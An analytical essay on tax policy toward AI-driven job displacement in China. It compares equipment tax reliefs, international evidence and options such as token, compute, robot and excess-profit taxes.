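Some VAT rules do more than return the tax a firm has paid. *平稳“换挡”，精准享惠*, by the accounting firm KPMG (2026), describes the reliefs that remained when China's VAT law took effect in January. Advanced manufacturers may subtract an extra 5% of their input VAT from what they owe, and makers of chips and machine tools an extra 15%. On the machine in the example, 5% of 13,000 yuan is 650 yuan and 15% is 1,950 yuan. These are subsidies, but they reduce the machine's price by less than 2%. Firms also get them on raw materials and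 other purchases, so only part of the money encourages automation.

Few of the employers who might replace office workers with AI can claim this bonus. According to a notice from the city of Chongqing, *关于开展2025年度先进制造业企业增值税加计抵减相关工作的通知* (2025), a firm must earn more than half its sales from manufacturing and hold official high-technology status to count as an advanced manufacturer. That status depends partly on how many research staff the firm employs. Insurers and translation agencies cannot qualify because their sales do not come from manufacturing.

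The refunds Jiang mentioned are for firms whose input VAT exceeds the VAT on their sales, which often happens when a company builds a factory before it has much to sell. Without a refund, the firm carries the unused credit forward. If the 13,000 yuan in the example went unused for two years, the company would lose about 1,200 yuan at 5% interest. A prompt refund prevents that loss but doesn't reduce the machine's cost below its price before VAT.

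The government has also made these refunds less generous. In *China VAT Rebate Policy Updates Effective September 2025*, Huld explains that only manufacturing, research and technical services, software and IT services, and ecological protection have kept full refunds since September 2025. Most other sectors get partial refunds. KPMG's *增值税期末留抵退税政策进一步完善* (2025) describes the change as replacing a series of temporary policies with a permanent system. Jiang's complaint therefore fits software firms and factories better than shops, banks or hotels. AI developers are among the firms that still get full refunds. Prompt refunds matter to them because they may spend heavily on servers long before they have sales to match.

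Software producers get a more valuable relief. The state refunds the VAT they owe above 3% of their sales of software they developed themselves. Suppose a producer sells a program for 100,000 yuan, charges 13,000 yuan of VAT, and has paid 2,000 yuan of VAT on its own purchases. It owes 11,000 yuan, and the state returns 8,000 yuan of that. The customer can still reclaim the full 13,000 yuan. If competition forces the producer to pass on its refund, the customer gets the program for up to 8% less. KPMG notes that this relief has no expiry date. It covers software products, so a company that sells access to an AI model as an online service may not qualify.

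China's tax relief for research makes it cheaper to employ an engineer who develops AI than a clerk on the same pay whom the AI might replace. A company can deduct 200 yuan from its taxable profit for every 100 yuan of qualifying research spending, including researchers' wages. At the standard rate, the extra deduction on 100,000 yuan of wages saves 25,000 yuan in tax. That is more than the 18,750 yuan that the employer contributions in the example cost the company after tax.

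High-technology firms pay 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. This raises their after-tax returns, but it doesn't favour machines over people, because deductions for machines and wages both save less tax at the lower rate. Immediate deduction of the machine in the example also gains these firms less, about 2,800 yuan compared with 4,700 yuan for a firm that pays the standard rate.

### Where the rules favour workers

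For some employers, VAT raises the cost of machines relative to workers. Small businesses that use a simplified method pay a low percentage of their sales, currently 1% for most, and cannot reclaim VAT on purchases. The smallest pay no VAT on their sales. The machine costs such a business 113,000 yuan, while the workers cost 100,000 yuan if it hires them informally and pays no contributions.

Hospitals and schools are in a similar position, because medical care and formal education are exempt from VAT. PwC explained in a February note on the new rules that a firm cannot recover the VAT on equipment it uses only for exempt services. For a hospital, a 113,000-yuan machine is therefore 12,000 yuan cheaper than staff who cost 125,000 yuan with contributions, about half the difference for a factory.

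China also offers some tax relief for hiring. KPMG lists reductions for firms that hire former soldiers or people the state recently lifted out of poverty, and VAT refunds for firms that employ disabled people. All of these expire at the end of 2027, and firms get none of this relief for keeping an ordinary bookkeeper or hiring a graduate. This supports Jiang's view that firms have no stable incentive to employ people in general. But the extra VAT credits for manufacturers and the immediate deduction for equipment expire on the same date, so much of the tax advantage for machines is formally temporary too.

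One tax concession for labour has already ended. Companies that handled staffing for others could exclude certain pass-through costs from the sales on which they owed VAT. KPMG reports that the government did not renew this rule for human-resource outsourcing in 2026. Customers who can reclaim VAT lose little, but outsourced staff may become more expensive for a hospital or small business that cannot.

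KPMG wrote in January that the new law keeps the structure of VAT and the burden on firms basically unchanged. The law also lets the State Council create special VAT reliefs for purposes that include employment, so a broader incentive for hiring would fit within the existing system.

### An American yardstick

A comparison of one machine with one group of workers cannot measure the bias of a whole tax system. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, tried to do that for the United States by working out an effective tax rate on each. For labour, they compared what a worker costs an employer with what the worker gets out of it:

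effective tax on labour = [salary × (income tax rate + payroll tax rate) + (1 − φ) × benefits] ÷ (salary + benefits)

Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that workers value each dollar their employer spends on benefits such as health insurance at 65 cents, so they count the other 35 cents as tax. With a 15.3% payroll tax, which funds social insurance, and an average income tax of about 10%, they estimate the effective tax on American labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%.

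The effective tax on capital measures how far taxes reduce the return on an investment. The figures here are averages across different kinds of company and across investment paid for with shareholders' money or with debt. The effective tax on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. More generous depreciation rules accounted for about half of the fall.

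Depreciation has so much influence because immediate deduction can eliminate the company's tax on an ordinary investment. If a Chinese firm taxed at 25% buys a machine for 100,000 yuan, the deduction saves it 25,000 yuan, so it has put in 75,000 yuan of its own. If the machine brings in 110,000 yuan a year later and then wears out, the firm pays 27,500 yuan in tax and keeps 82,500 yuan. That is a 10% return on 75,000 yuan, the same return the machine would have earned without tax. If the firm borrows the money, it can also deduct the interest, and the effective tax can fall below zero.

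The American formula gives only a rough estimate for China, and the result depends heavily on φ. Chinese workers pay about 10.5% of their wages in contributions, on top of the employer's share. Someone earning 100,000 yuan a year owes less than 1,000 yuan in income tax, because the first 60,000 yuan is tax-free. The effective tax on this worker is about 29% of what the employer spends if workers regard contributions as money lost, but about 11% if they value each yuan of contributions at 0.65 yuan.

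Young workers who doubt they will ever draw a good pension probably face a rate closer to 29%, and older workers with secure entitlements a rate closer to 11%. Even the lower rate is above the tax the company pays on the return from a machine whose cost it can deduct at once. But shareholders may owe further tax on their dividends, and many Chinese employers pay contributions on less than their workers' full wages, so the true gap could be smaller.

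The American figures are also out of date, because Congress has changed the depreciation rules again. Critics dispute the conclusions drawn from them too. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects to the idea that machines such as supermarket self-checkouts displace people without making them more productive, because that idea ignores what cashiers can do when they no longer have to run the tills. This objection concerns whether a tax advantage for machines harms workers and doesn't affect the measured tax rates. The best evidence on whether the advantage harms workers comes from times when governments changed it.

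### China makes equipment cheaper

The largest such change in China concerned VAT. Under the rules of 1994, firms could reclaim VAT on materials but not on equipment. The rate was 17%, so a machine priced at 100,000 yuan before tax cost a firm 117,000 yuan. In 2004 the government began to let firms in selected industries in three north-eastern provinces recover that tax. It later added other regions, then the whole country in 2009. For a firm that could use the full credit, the reform cut the cost of equipment by about 14.5%, many times the value of today's 5% bonus. The reform ended a penalty on machines, so an ordinary credit is a poor example of favouritism.

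Because the reform was introduced gradually, economists could compare firms that had the new right with firms that did not. In *How Do Tax Incentives Affect Investment and Productivity?*, Yongzheng Liu and Jie Mao (2019) estimated that the reform raised investment at the firms it covered by about 38% and their productivity by about 9%. Jing Cai and Ann Harrison (2011) studied the early years in *The Value-Added Tax Reform Puzzle* and found that employment fell in the provinces and industries that went first. That result is the most direct support for the view that cheaper machines put Chinese workers out of work. But the north-east had many old state-owned factories that were cutting staff anyway, and comparing it with other regions may not fully remove the effect of their decline.

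Accelerated depreciation had less influence and cannot have displaced many workers, because firms made little use of it. From 2014 the government let firms in six industries write off new equipment faster, and it later extended the rule to the rest of manufacturing. Wei Cui, Jeffrey Hicks and Jing Xing (2022), in *Cash on the Table?*, examined tax returns from one large province and found that firms did not claim the relief on most qualifying investment. A firm with no taxable profit gains nothing from an early deduction, and some firms may not have thought the paperwork worthwhile.

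### American plants bought more machines and hired more people

The United States has used similar tax relief, called bonus depreciation, on and off since 2002. It lets firms deduct much of the cost of equipment in the first year. The share was 30% at first, then 50%, and has at times been 100%. Zwick and Mahon followed more than 120,000 firms and found that investment in eligible equipment rose 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, compared with equipment that didn't qualify, according to the Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment*.

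In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2022) used confidential census records to study how bonus depreciation affected jobs in American factories. Bonus depreciation is worth most for equipment that firms would otherwise write off slowly, so some industries gained more from it than others. They compared plants that benefited more with plants that benefited less, before and after the policy began. The plants that benefited more invested more and employed more people, with the largest increase among production workers. Wages and productivity did not rise.

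Cheaper equipment has two opposite effects on employment. A firm needs fewer workers for each unit it makes, but its costs fall, so it can lower its prices and sell more. For example, if a plant needs ten workers to make 1,000 parts a day and new machines reduce that to nine, it has to sell about 11% more parts to keep all ten. If it sells less than that, it needs fewer than ten workers, but if sales rise to 1,200 parts, it needs almost eleven. Curtis and colleagues concluded that growth in output was the main effect in American manufacturing, and that production workers and machines complemented each other, so a plant with more machines needed more people to run them.

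But comparisons between plants can miss jobs lost at competitors. Studies of whole local economies capture more of these losses. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties whose industries benefited more from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries benefited less. According to a summary by Acemoglu and colleagues, employment rose by 2% and investment by 3.3% in counties at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 25th, while wages did not change. The policy cost about $53,000 per job.

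In the county results, employment rose once and then stayed at its new level, but the stock of capital kept growing. Garrett and colleagues took this to mean that replacing people with machines becomes easier for firms over time. A government that judged the policy after two or three years would see the new jobs but could miss part of the automation.

### South Korea cuts its credit

South Korea moved in the opposite direction. Since 2002 it had given firms a tax credit for investing in automated equipment, on top of normal depreciation. In August 2017 the government announced that it would reduce the credit. Yoon (2017) reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that this might slow automation. Headlines called the change a robot tax, but it reduced a subsidy and did not tax robots. From 2018 the credit fell from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and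 from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept their 7%.

Braun (2026) studied the result with four co-authors in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. The new government had cut the credit to reduce inequality between large and small firms, not in response to trends in automation, which makes the change a fairly good natural experiment. Braun and her co-authors compared robot installations in Korean industries with installations in the same industries in Japan from 2014 to 2021. After the cut, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than expected from the comparison with Japan. Within South Korea, installations fell more in industries where more firms had lost part of the credit.

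The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the cut in the credit is unlikely to have caused all of this fall. A medium-sized firm that bought a robot for $100,000 lost $2,000 from the cut. Only about a quarter of large firms used the credit, according to tax records that Braun cites from a study by Kang and colleagues. Korean installations had also begun to drop in 2017, when firms should have been hurrying to buy robots before the credit shrank. In Braun's statistical test, Japanese and Korean installations moved in parallel before the reform, which supports her estimate, but a downturn that hit Korean electronics harder than Japanese electronics would produce much the same pattern.

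Braun compared Korean firms that lost part of the credit with similar firms that kept it. On average, she found no clear change in the number of employees. Older and larger firms, which can usually borrow easily, took on about 4% more people and kept up their investment. Their total wage bill did not clearly rise, so the new staff were probably low-paid. These firms also became more profitable, which suggests the credit had encouraged them to buy robots they didn't need. Younger and smaller firms, which find it harder to borrow, cut their investment by around 5% of their assets and did not hire.

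An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), said simply that affected firms increased employment, but the later result for all firms together does not support that. The Korean case shows that a government can withdraw a subsidy for automation without obvious harm to jobs, and perhaps with a small gain at strong firms, but it gives no reason to expect many new jobs. The lesson about weaker firms may matter more for China, because many Chinese companies are already short of orders and cash.

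### What changes with AI

Evidence about factory machines may be a poor guide to AI in offices. American plants hired more production workers because someone had to load, run and repair the new equipment. An insurer with an AI system that settles simple claims from start to finish needs a few people to check the results, but it does not need to hire another clerk for each additional batch of claims.

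The insurer is also less likely to grow enough to keep its clerks. If they account for 5% of its costs and AI does half their work for almost nothing, total costs fall by about 2.5%. The insurer would have to sell twice as many policies to keep every clerk busy, and it would hardly do that even if it passed the whole saving on to customers. Jobs should hold up better in work such as translation or software development, where labour makes up most of the price and customers may buy much more when the price falls.

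A Bank of Korea study gives some grounds for optimism. It found that firms that introduced robots employed about 2% fewer people than firms that did not, while firms that introduced AI employed more, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. But, as with China's listed companies, the firms that adopted AI may already have been growing. Results from firms that used AI to forecast demand or inspect products are also weak evidence of what happens when a firm uses it to do a clerk's whole job.

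Most offices rent AI instead of buying it as equipment, paying a developer by the month or by the amount they use. A company that spends 100,000 yuan on an AI service pays 6% VAT, recovers it, and deducts the fee from its profit in the same year, as it would with wages. It can't use accelerated depreciation because it hasn't bought an asset. The developer or data centre that owns the servers gets that relief, and the customer benefits only if the relief lowers the price of the service.

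If China withdrew every special relief for equipment, the change would therefore affect factories and companies that build data centres first. An insurer replacing its clerks would still compare a cost of 100,000 yuan for the AI service with 125,000 yuan for the staff. Cutting the employer's contribution rate from 25% to 20% would narrow that gap by 5,000 yuan, but the government would lose contributions worth 5% of wages on every covered job in the country, including the great majority that AI is not about to replace.

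## What an AI tax could be charged on

The government would need a tax base other than equipment to make the insurer that rents its AI pay. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American legislators, from a water fee for data centres to a surcharge on employers for displaced workers. The table compares six bases that could fit Jiang's idea. The payer is whoever sends the money to the state, and may pass the cost on to customers or staff.

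| Tax base | Who pays | What the tax office must observe | How a firm could avoid it | Does it hit AI that helps workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each job replaced | Employer | Why each job ended | Give another reason, outsource, never hire | Not in principle |
| Robots or software | Owner or user | Which purchases count as automation | Relabel the equipment or rent it | Yes |
| Computing power | Data-centre operator | Chips, electricity or receipts | Use data centres abroad | Yes |
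| Tokens or AI services | AI company or its customer | Usage or sales | Run a model in-house or abroad | Yes |
| Unusually high AI profits | AI company | Profit above a normal return | Shift profits abroad | Hardly |
| Dividends and capital gains | Shareholder | Payouts and share sales | Hold the shares, or own them through a foreign company | Hardly |

### A firm that shrinks from 1,000 staff to 900

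A charge for each job replaced best fits the name "AI substitution tax". Suppose a company with 1,000 staff installs AI and has 900 a year later. It dismissed 40 people whose work the AI now does, left 30 posts empty when their holders retired, and dismissed 30 people because sales were weak. Suppose also that the tax is 25,000 yuan per job, the amount the employer in the earlier example paid in contributions on a salary of 100,000 yuan.

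| What the law counts | Taxable jobs | Tax (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals caused by AI | 40 | 1.00 |
| Dismissals caused by AI, plus unfilled retirements | 70 | 1.75 |
| All dismissals, whatever the cause | 70 | 1.75 |
| The whole fall in staff | 100 | 2.50 |

Counting only the 40 dismissals would miss the hiring freeze, which so far seems to be the main way AI displaces people in China. To count the retirements too, officials would have to know whether the company would have filled those posts without AI, and with sales falling, it might not have. A tax on all dismissals or on the whole fall in staff avoids such questions, but it charges the company for losing customers, when it can least afford to pay.

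The example is also simpler than any real case because it states why each job ended. A manager who needs to save money because sales are down may dismiss the people whose work AI can do, and then both causes apply to the same job. If only dismissals caused by AI are taxed, the company will attribute all 70 to weak sales.

Chen Kuo-liang (2026), in *向未來課稅？機器人稅*, gives a harder case. A customer service team of ten shrinks to two after the employer brings in AI, and the two who stay handle all the old work and have time left for sales and new products. The AI changed how the whole team works rather than taking over eight complete jobs. Chen, who teaches public finance at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, concludes that a tax office could not establish who had been replaced, to what extent, or how much to charge.

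Better records would help a little. A bill in the United States Congress would make large employers and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Statisticians could use these reports, but employers would probably be less candid if they were taxed on each layoff they reported.

The company could avoid the tax more simply by outsourcing. Suppose it closes the 40-person department and gives the work to a contractor that does it with AI and five new employees. The company has replaced its staff with a supplier, and the contractor has not replaced any of its own staff. A law could treat outsourcing as substitution, but it would then also tax companies whose contractors use no AI.

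If a new rival opens with AI and 300 people and does as much business as the older company, it would owe nothing because its staff has never fallen. The older company, which still employs 900 people, could owe 2.5 million yuan. The tax would then help the smaller employer take customers from the larger one. It would also make every firm more careful about hiring, because any new post might later lead to a charge.

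A tax on companies that have few workers relative to their sales would cover both the contractor and the new firm. It would also cover many companies for reasons unrelated to AI. Power stations, for example, have always needed few workers, and some manufacturers employ few because they buy most of their parts from other companies.

### Robots and software

Officials could assess a robot tax from invoices and asset registers, which show what a firm has bought, without having to find out who lost a job. But the law would still have to define a robot. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the American economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking what counts as one. A packing line might be counted as one robot or as twenty robotic arms, and a charge per robot would encourage manufacturers to sell it as a single robot.

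Software is harder to define because firms often get AI through updates to programs they already use. An update might, for example, let a firm's bookkeeping software process invoices by itself. Zhong and Song (2026), in *如何向AI征税*, an analysis for the Chinese broker Sinolink Securities, expected firms to have a great deal of room to avoid the tax because the line between servers, automated equipment and software updates is blurred. Cutting an existing tax credit, as South Korea did, is easier because the credit rules already state which equipment qualifies.

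A robot tax also falls on machines that assist workers rather than replace them. A surgical robot is useless without a surgeon, and a lifting machine may let a nurse with a bad back keep working. Legislators could exempt such equipment, but officials would then again have to judge how each machine affects jobs, and taxing machines would no longer be simple.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) oppose a tax on owning robots because it discourages productive investment, but accept a tax on services that robots provide to consumers because it works like any other tax on consumption. Under their rule, a meal delivered by robot would be taxed, but a robot that welds car bodies would not. This makes sense for raising revenue with little damage to investment, but less sense for Jiang's purpose, since a displaced welder needs help as much as a displaced courier.

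### Computing power

Data centres are much harder to hide than software because they are large, expensive buildings that use a lot of metered electricity. The most detailed plan to tax them comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the committee's Democratic staff, would first end three tax breaks for new centres, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs. It would then charge operators a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts, meaning everything they take in before costs.

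Much of the plan deals with exemptions and reductions. Small company IT departments would be exempt if the company sells no AI or cloud services, and so would small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. For all but the biggest operators, equipment from before 2024 would reduce the tax. For example, a centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay a fifth less.

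The plan also covers companies that use their own data centres and so have no receipts from them. The tax office would calculate a minimum taxable amount by adding part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the yearly running costs and a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on that amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. Suppose a technology company builds a centre for $5 billion and uses it only for its own AI. If the tax office counted $1 billion of that cost each year, added $500 million of running costs and then a 20% margin, the minimum would be $1.8 billion, and a 3% tax would come to $54 million. The rule would apply only to the largest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets.

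The staff wrote only that the issue of foreign data centres serving American customers "merits further consideration". That is a serious gap, because computing can move abroad more easily than a factory. The Tax Foundation warned that computing could also move abroad if AI data centres lost immediate deduction, which Wyden and another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, both want to end for them. Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also make operators report their electricity and water use.

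A data-centre tax applies whether a centre runs a hospital's diagnostic tool or software that replaces the hospital's receptionists. Under Wyden's definition, a taxed centre does not have to run AI, because the definition also covers buildings that store and transmit ordinary data.

Computing power also doesn't rise in step with the work AI does. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes Mooncake, a Chinese system that uses separate groups of machines to read questions and write answers, so the same hardware can handle 75% more requests. With a fixed tax on each server, this would cut the tax per request by 43%. In a country short of computing power, that would be a welcome incentive to use it efficiently, but revenue would lag behind the use of AI. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* similarly argues that a compute tax loses part of its base as developers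 learn to train models with less computing.

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Such a tax could slow the adoption of AI in China, where the government wants it in almost every industry by 2035.

### A yuan per million tokens

A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly bill business customers by the token. Greg Casar, an American congressman who has introduced a bill to tax tokens, argues in the American Prospect that sellers already count them to know what to charge. A government could tax that count without inspecting jobs or machines.

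China used about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to *AI时代税制怎么改？* (2026), the newspaper China Business Journal's interview with the tax scholar Li Xuhong. The revenue from a levy of one yuan per million tokens would then be:

140 trillion tokens × 365 days ÷ 1 million × 1 yuan ≈ 51 billion yuan a year

This assumes that use stays the same after the levy and that the state collects it on every token. The sum is about 0.6% of the social insurance contributions China collected in 2024.

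Token use is growing so fast that the estimate will soon be out of date, and it is unclear how much there is to tax. For June 2026, CCTV News' *按需用、可计价 词元消费时代全面来临* (2026) gives nearly 175 trillion tokens a day, while People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion. The levy would raise about 64 billion yuan on the lower count and 183 billion on the higher. The two counts probably cover different kinds of use, and lawmakers would have to choose which count to use.

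One yuan looks modest compared with list prices. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by a government research academy, gives an average 2026 price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones. It doesn't state the unit, but such prices are normally per million tokens. If so, the levy would add about 7% to the average Chinese price and less than 1% to the foreign one. In late 2025, when the Chinese average was 6.8 yuan, it would have added about 15%. A fixed charge per token therefore raises prices proportionally more for cheaper models, which in this comparison are the Chinese ones.

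However, few users can be paying the average price. At 13.46 yuan per million, 500 trillion tokens a day would cost about 2.5 trillion yuan a year. That is roughly twice the size of China's core AI industry in 2025, which China Business Journal put at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. Even allowing for rapid growth, much of the use must be free, in-house or far cheaper than the average, and a yuan is a much heavier charge on those tokens.

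The provider of a free chatbot would owe the levy without receiving anything, and would probably limit free use or start charging for it. The government could tax sales instead, but then a company that gives its chatbot away and earns money from advertising beside it would pay nothing on the chatbot.

In-house models are a bigger problem. Several leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A bank that runs one on its own servers never buys a token, so the tax office would have to rely on the bank's own count or put a meter in its server room. Under Casar's bill, a company using an open-weight model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). But officials would then have to establish why staff numbers fell, as with the company of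 1,000, which a token tax was supposed to avoid. Valuing in-house use by its cost, as Wyden's staff would do for data centres, looks more workable for large firms.

Foreign models also raise the question of where to charge the tax. Zhong and Song warn that companies could generate tokens in a country with no tax and use them in one with a high tax. Charging the tax where the customer is located would deal with ordinary sales, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* lists capturing value where people use the AI as one of the main advantages of token taxes. But the tax would not apply to a Chinese company whose foreign subsidiary runs the model and sends home only the finished report.

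Sellers could also lower their levy by changing what counts as a token. If a developer redesigns its model to split text into pieces twice as long, the same contract uses half as many tokens and incurs half the levy. Casar would address this by charging the higher of two amounts, one based on the value of the tokens a company sells and the other on its revenue from AI. Osmonbekov reports that the rates start at 2% and 3% respectively when unemployment is at or below 5%, and increase as unemployment rises. A percentage also avoids burdening cheap models more than expensive ones.

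Even if tokens were counted perfectly, they would be a poor measure of displaced labour. In CCTV's report, the manager of a Guiyang company that makes AI short dramas says a 30-episode script that used to take a writer 30 days now takes three, with people only polishing the AI's draft. The manager also says one minute of high-definition video uses about 3 million tokens. The levy on that minute would be about 3 yuan. If drafting and redrafting the script took 2 million tokens, the levy for replacing 27 days of a writer's work would be 2 yuan.

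The levy would hardly affect the insurer's decision about its clerks either. Suppose a clerk settles 5,000 claims a year and the AI needs 100,000 tokens for each. The AI would use 500 million tokens a year, so at one yuan per million the insurer would owe 500 yuan, compared with the 125,000 yuan it would spend on a clerk, including contributions. A tax at that rate would raise money without saving many jobs. It would also charge an accountant who uses AI to check her own figures at the same rate as a firm that had dismissed its accountants.

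Supporters also disagree about whose tokens to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumers' use of chatbots but exempt business use, because a tax on business inputs can pile up as each firm in a supply chain passes it on to the next. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed the reverse. His campaign told Bloomberg Tax that his token tax would fall on large-scale corporate use, not on consumers. Steyer's choice makes more sense for a substitution tax, since employers are the ones who replace staff. If business use were exempt, a company that replaced workers with AI would not pay the tax, but the workers it dismissed would still be taxed on their own chatbot use.

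### Profits and shareholders

The state could tax the money people make from AI instead of charging for its use. A tax on unusually high profits exempts a normal return, which is roughly what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. If an AI company has invested 10 billion yuan and the normal return is 8%, its first 800 million yuan of profit is exempt. If it earns 2 billion, the remaining 1.2 billion is taxable. At a rate of 40%, the company pays 480 million and keeps a return of 15.2%, so the investment is still well worth making.

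Such a tax should therefore do little to slow the spread of useful AI. But it is hard to decide what counts as a normal return. Investors in a risky field may put money into ten companies expecting nine to fail, so the tenth has to earn far more than 8% for the group to break even. If a government taxes the successful company heavily and gives nothing back to the failed ones, it will discourage investment.

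The revenue may also be slow to come. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no US federal corporate income tax, while large technology companies earn a great deal from the equipment and services behind AI. In China, competition among AI companies may pass much of the gain on to their customers. According to 金融界, model prices rose in 2026 only after a two-year price war. When AI is cheap, an insurer that uses it to shrink its claims department sees the savings in its own profits, which a tax limited to AI companies would miss. Farquharson reported that Chinese economists are discussing a tax on monopoly profits from AI, and they would have to decide whether it covers companies like this insurer.

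Multinational companies can also move profits, for instance by registering a model's patents and code with a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying it for their use. Zhong and Song regard this as the main obstacle to taxing AI profits, because a company may develop a model in one country, run it in another and sell its services in a third. They still prioritize higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, with AI and token taxes as supplements. A general tax on capital doesn't require a definition of AI, and it applies to both the insurer and the developer.

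Taxing shareholders has a similar advantage, because dividends and sales of listed shares leave a clear record. But a founder can put off a capital gains tax for decades by not selling, and can borrow against the shares in the meantime. China has also long exempted individuals from income tax on ordinary trading in listed shares, so a good part of any gains from AI falls outside the income tax. Harpaz's *Taxing AI* suggests higher rates in the United States on gains from selling stakes in "AI-intensive" firms. That narrower tax brings back the problem of defining which firms count, because a bank may use more AI than a small AI company does.

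Governments could take shares in AI companies rather than wait for profits or sales to tax. Osmonbekov reports that Bernie Sanders, an American senator, wants a one-off 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public part of the companies. Zhong and Song also favour public funds that own stakes in AI companies, and cite a Chinese state fund's investment in the AI developer DeepSeek. The share transfer that Life.ru attributed to Jiang is a proposal of this kind. Shares would pay the state well if AI companies became very profitable, but would give it little to spend before then, which may be when the first displaced workers need help.

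### Adapt existing taxes or create a new one?

Li Xuhong, deputy head of the Beijing National Accounting Institute, thinks China should improve its existing taxes before adding another. She objects to robot and compute taxes because their base is hard to define and they raise the cost of innovation. She thinks token taxes and other charges on AI services have administrative weaknesses, and that taxes on special AI profits raise valuation problems. She believes any new tax should first be shown to be necessary and workable.

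Li instead proposes that the authorities settle how existing taxes treat model subscriptions, algorithm licences, rented computing power and data sales. They would specify what kind of income each produces, which costs a firm may deduct, when the tax falls due, and what happens when the seller is abroad. Consumers would pay VAT on AI services, and businesses would be able to deduct it properly. To share out the gains, Li would collect tax more reliably from the people who ultimately receive them through dividends and share sales. She also questions whether companies with a strong market position need several tax reliefs at once.

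This approach fits the evidence on tax bases well. It doesn't require officials to decide which jobs AI took, and it avoids taxing a hospital for using a useful tool. It is also close to the second half of Jiang's June recommendation, a better balance between capital and labour, although Li puts more weight on encouraging innovation than on protecting jobs.

Its weakness is that existing taxes recover only part of what the state loses when AI replaces employees. In the earlier comparison, the AI service costs 100,000 yuan and the staff cost 125,000 yuan with contributions. An employer that switches to AI makes 25,000 yuan more profit and pays 6,250 yuan more in profit tax. The state loses 25,000 yuan of employer contributions and about 10,500 yuan of workers' contributions. Before counting any tax on the AI supplier's profit, the state is about 29,250 yuan worse off, and it may also have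 to pay unemployment benefits. The loss shrinks or disappears if enough of the workers find new jobs.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, argues for a new tax on different grounds. He told Bloomberg Tax that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinationals, whether or not AI is special. If so, Li's plan would rely on one of the weakest parts of the tax system. A charge on sales or tokens also raises money while AI companies are still making losses. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes starting with a surcharge of about 10% on token charges and holding the money in reserve for displaced workers until the need is clearer. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo, which buys AI services and says it is willing to pay the surcharge.

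Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center in Washington, doubt that a special tax on AI can both slow its use and raise a lot of money, as supporters want. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base and so raises little. Jiang's proposal has this problem too, because a "substitution tax" can pay for a safety net only if firms keep replacing people.

Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, object to fixing any policy in advance while nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. Casar's tax rate, which rises with unemployment, is one way to address this objection, but unemployment would be a poor trigger in China because the official rate leaves out many migrant workers.

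Li's sequence seems better for China now, because the tax office needs to know how to classify a model subscription and where a foreign seller owes tax before it can collect a token tax. The argument for a new tax becomes stronger if contributions fall because firms employ fewer people, or if most AI profits turn out to escape existing taxes.

### Proposals in China and abroad

Another adviser in China raised the subject before Jiang. In September 2025 Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at the State Information Center, a think tank under the national planning agency, warned that mass layoffs could cause social unrest. According to Bloomberg Tax's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025), he mentioned a "robot tax" as an idea that scholars in China and elsewhere had suggested for passing companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. Global Times' *征收“机器人税”,时机成熟了吗?*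 (2025) had already discussed whether the time for such a tax had come, after the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree commented on it publicly. Jiang went further than Shan by recommending that China explore a tax or fee, but neither is known to have specified what it would be charged on.

OpenAI was almost as vague. In a 13-page policy paper published in April 2026, it suggested that governments rely more on taxing capital, through capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and explore "taxes related to automated labor", in the words quoted by Fortune (2026). That wording is much less definite than Chen's reading of it as a plan for a surcharge on jobs that AI has completely replaced. OpenAI's reason was that a shift in income from wages to profits could erode the taxes that pay for pensions and health care, as Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026)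 reported. According to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*, OpenAI also wanted incentives tied to wages for firms that keep and retrain workers, which is close to what Jiang argued for in October.

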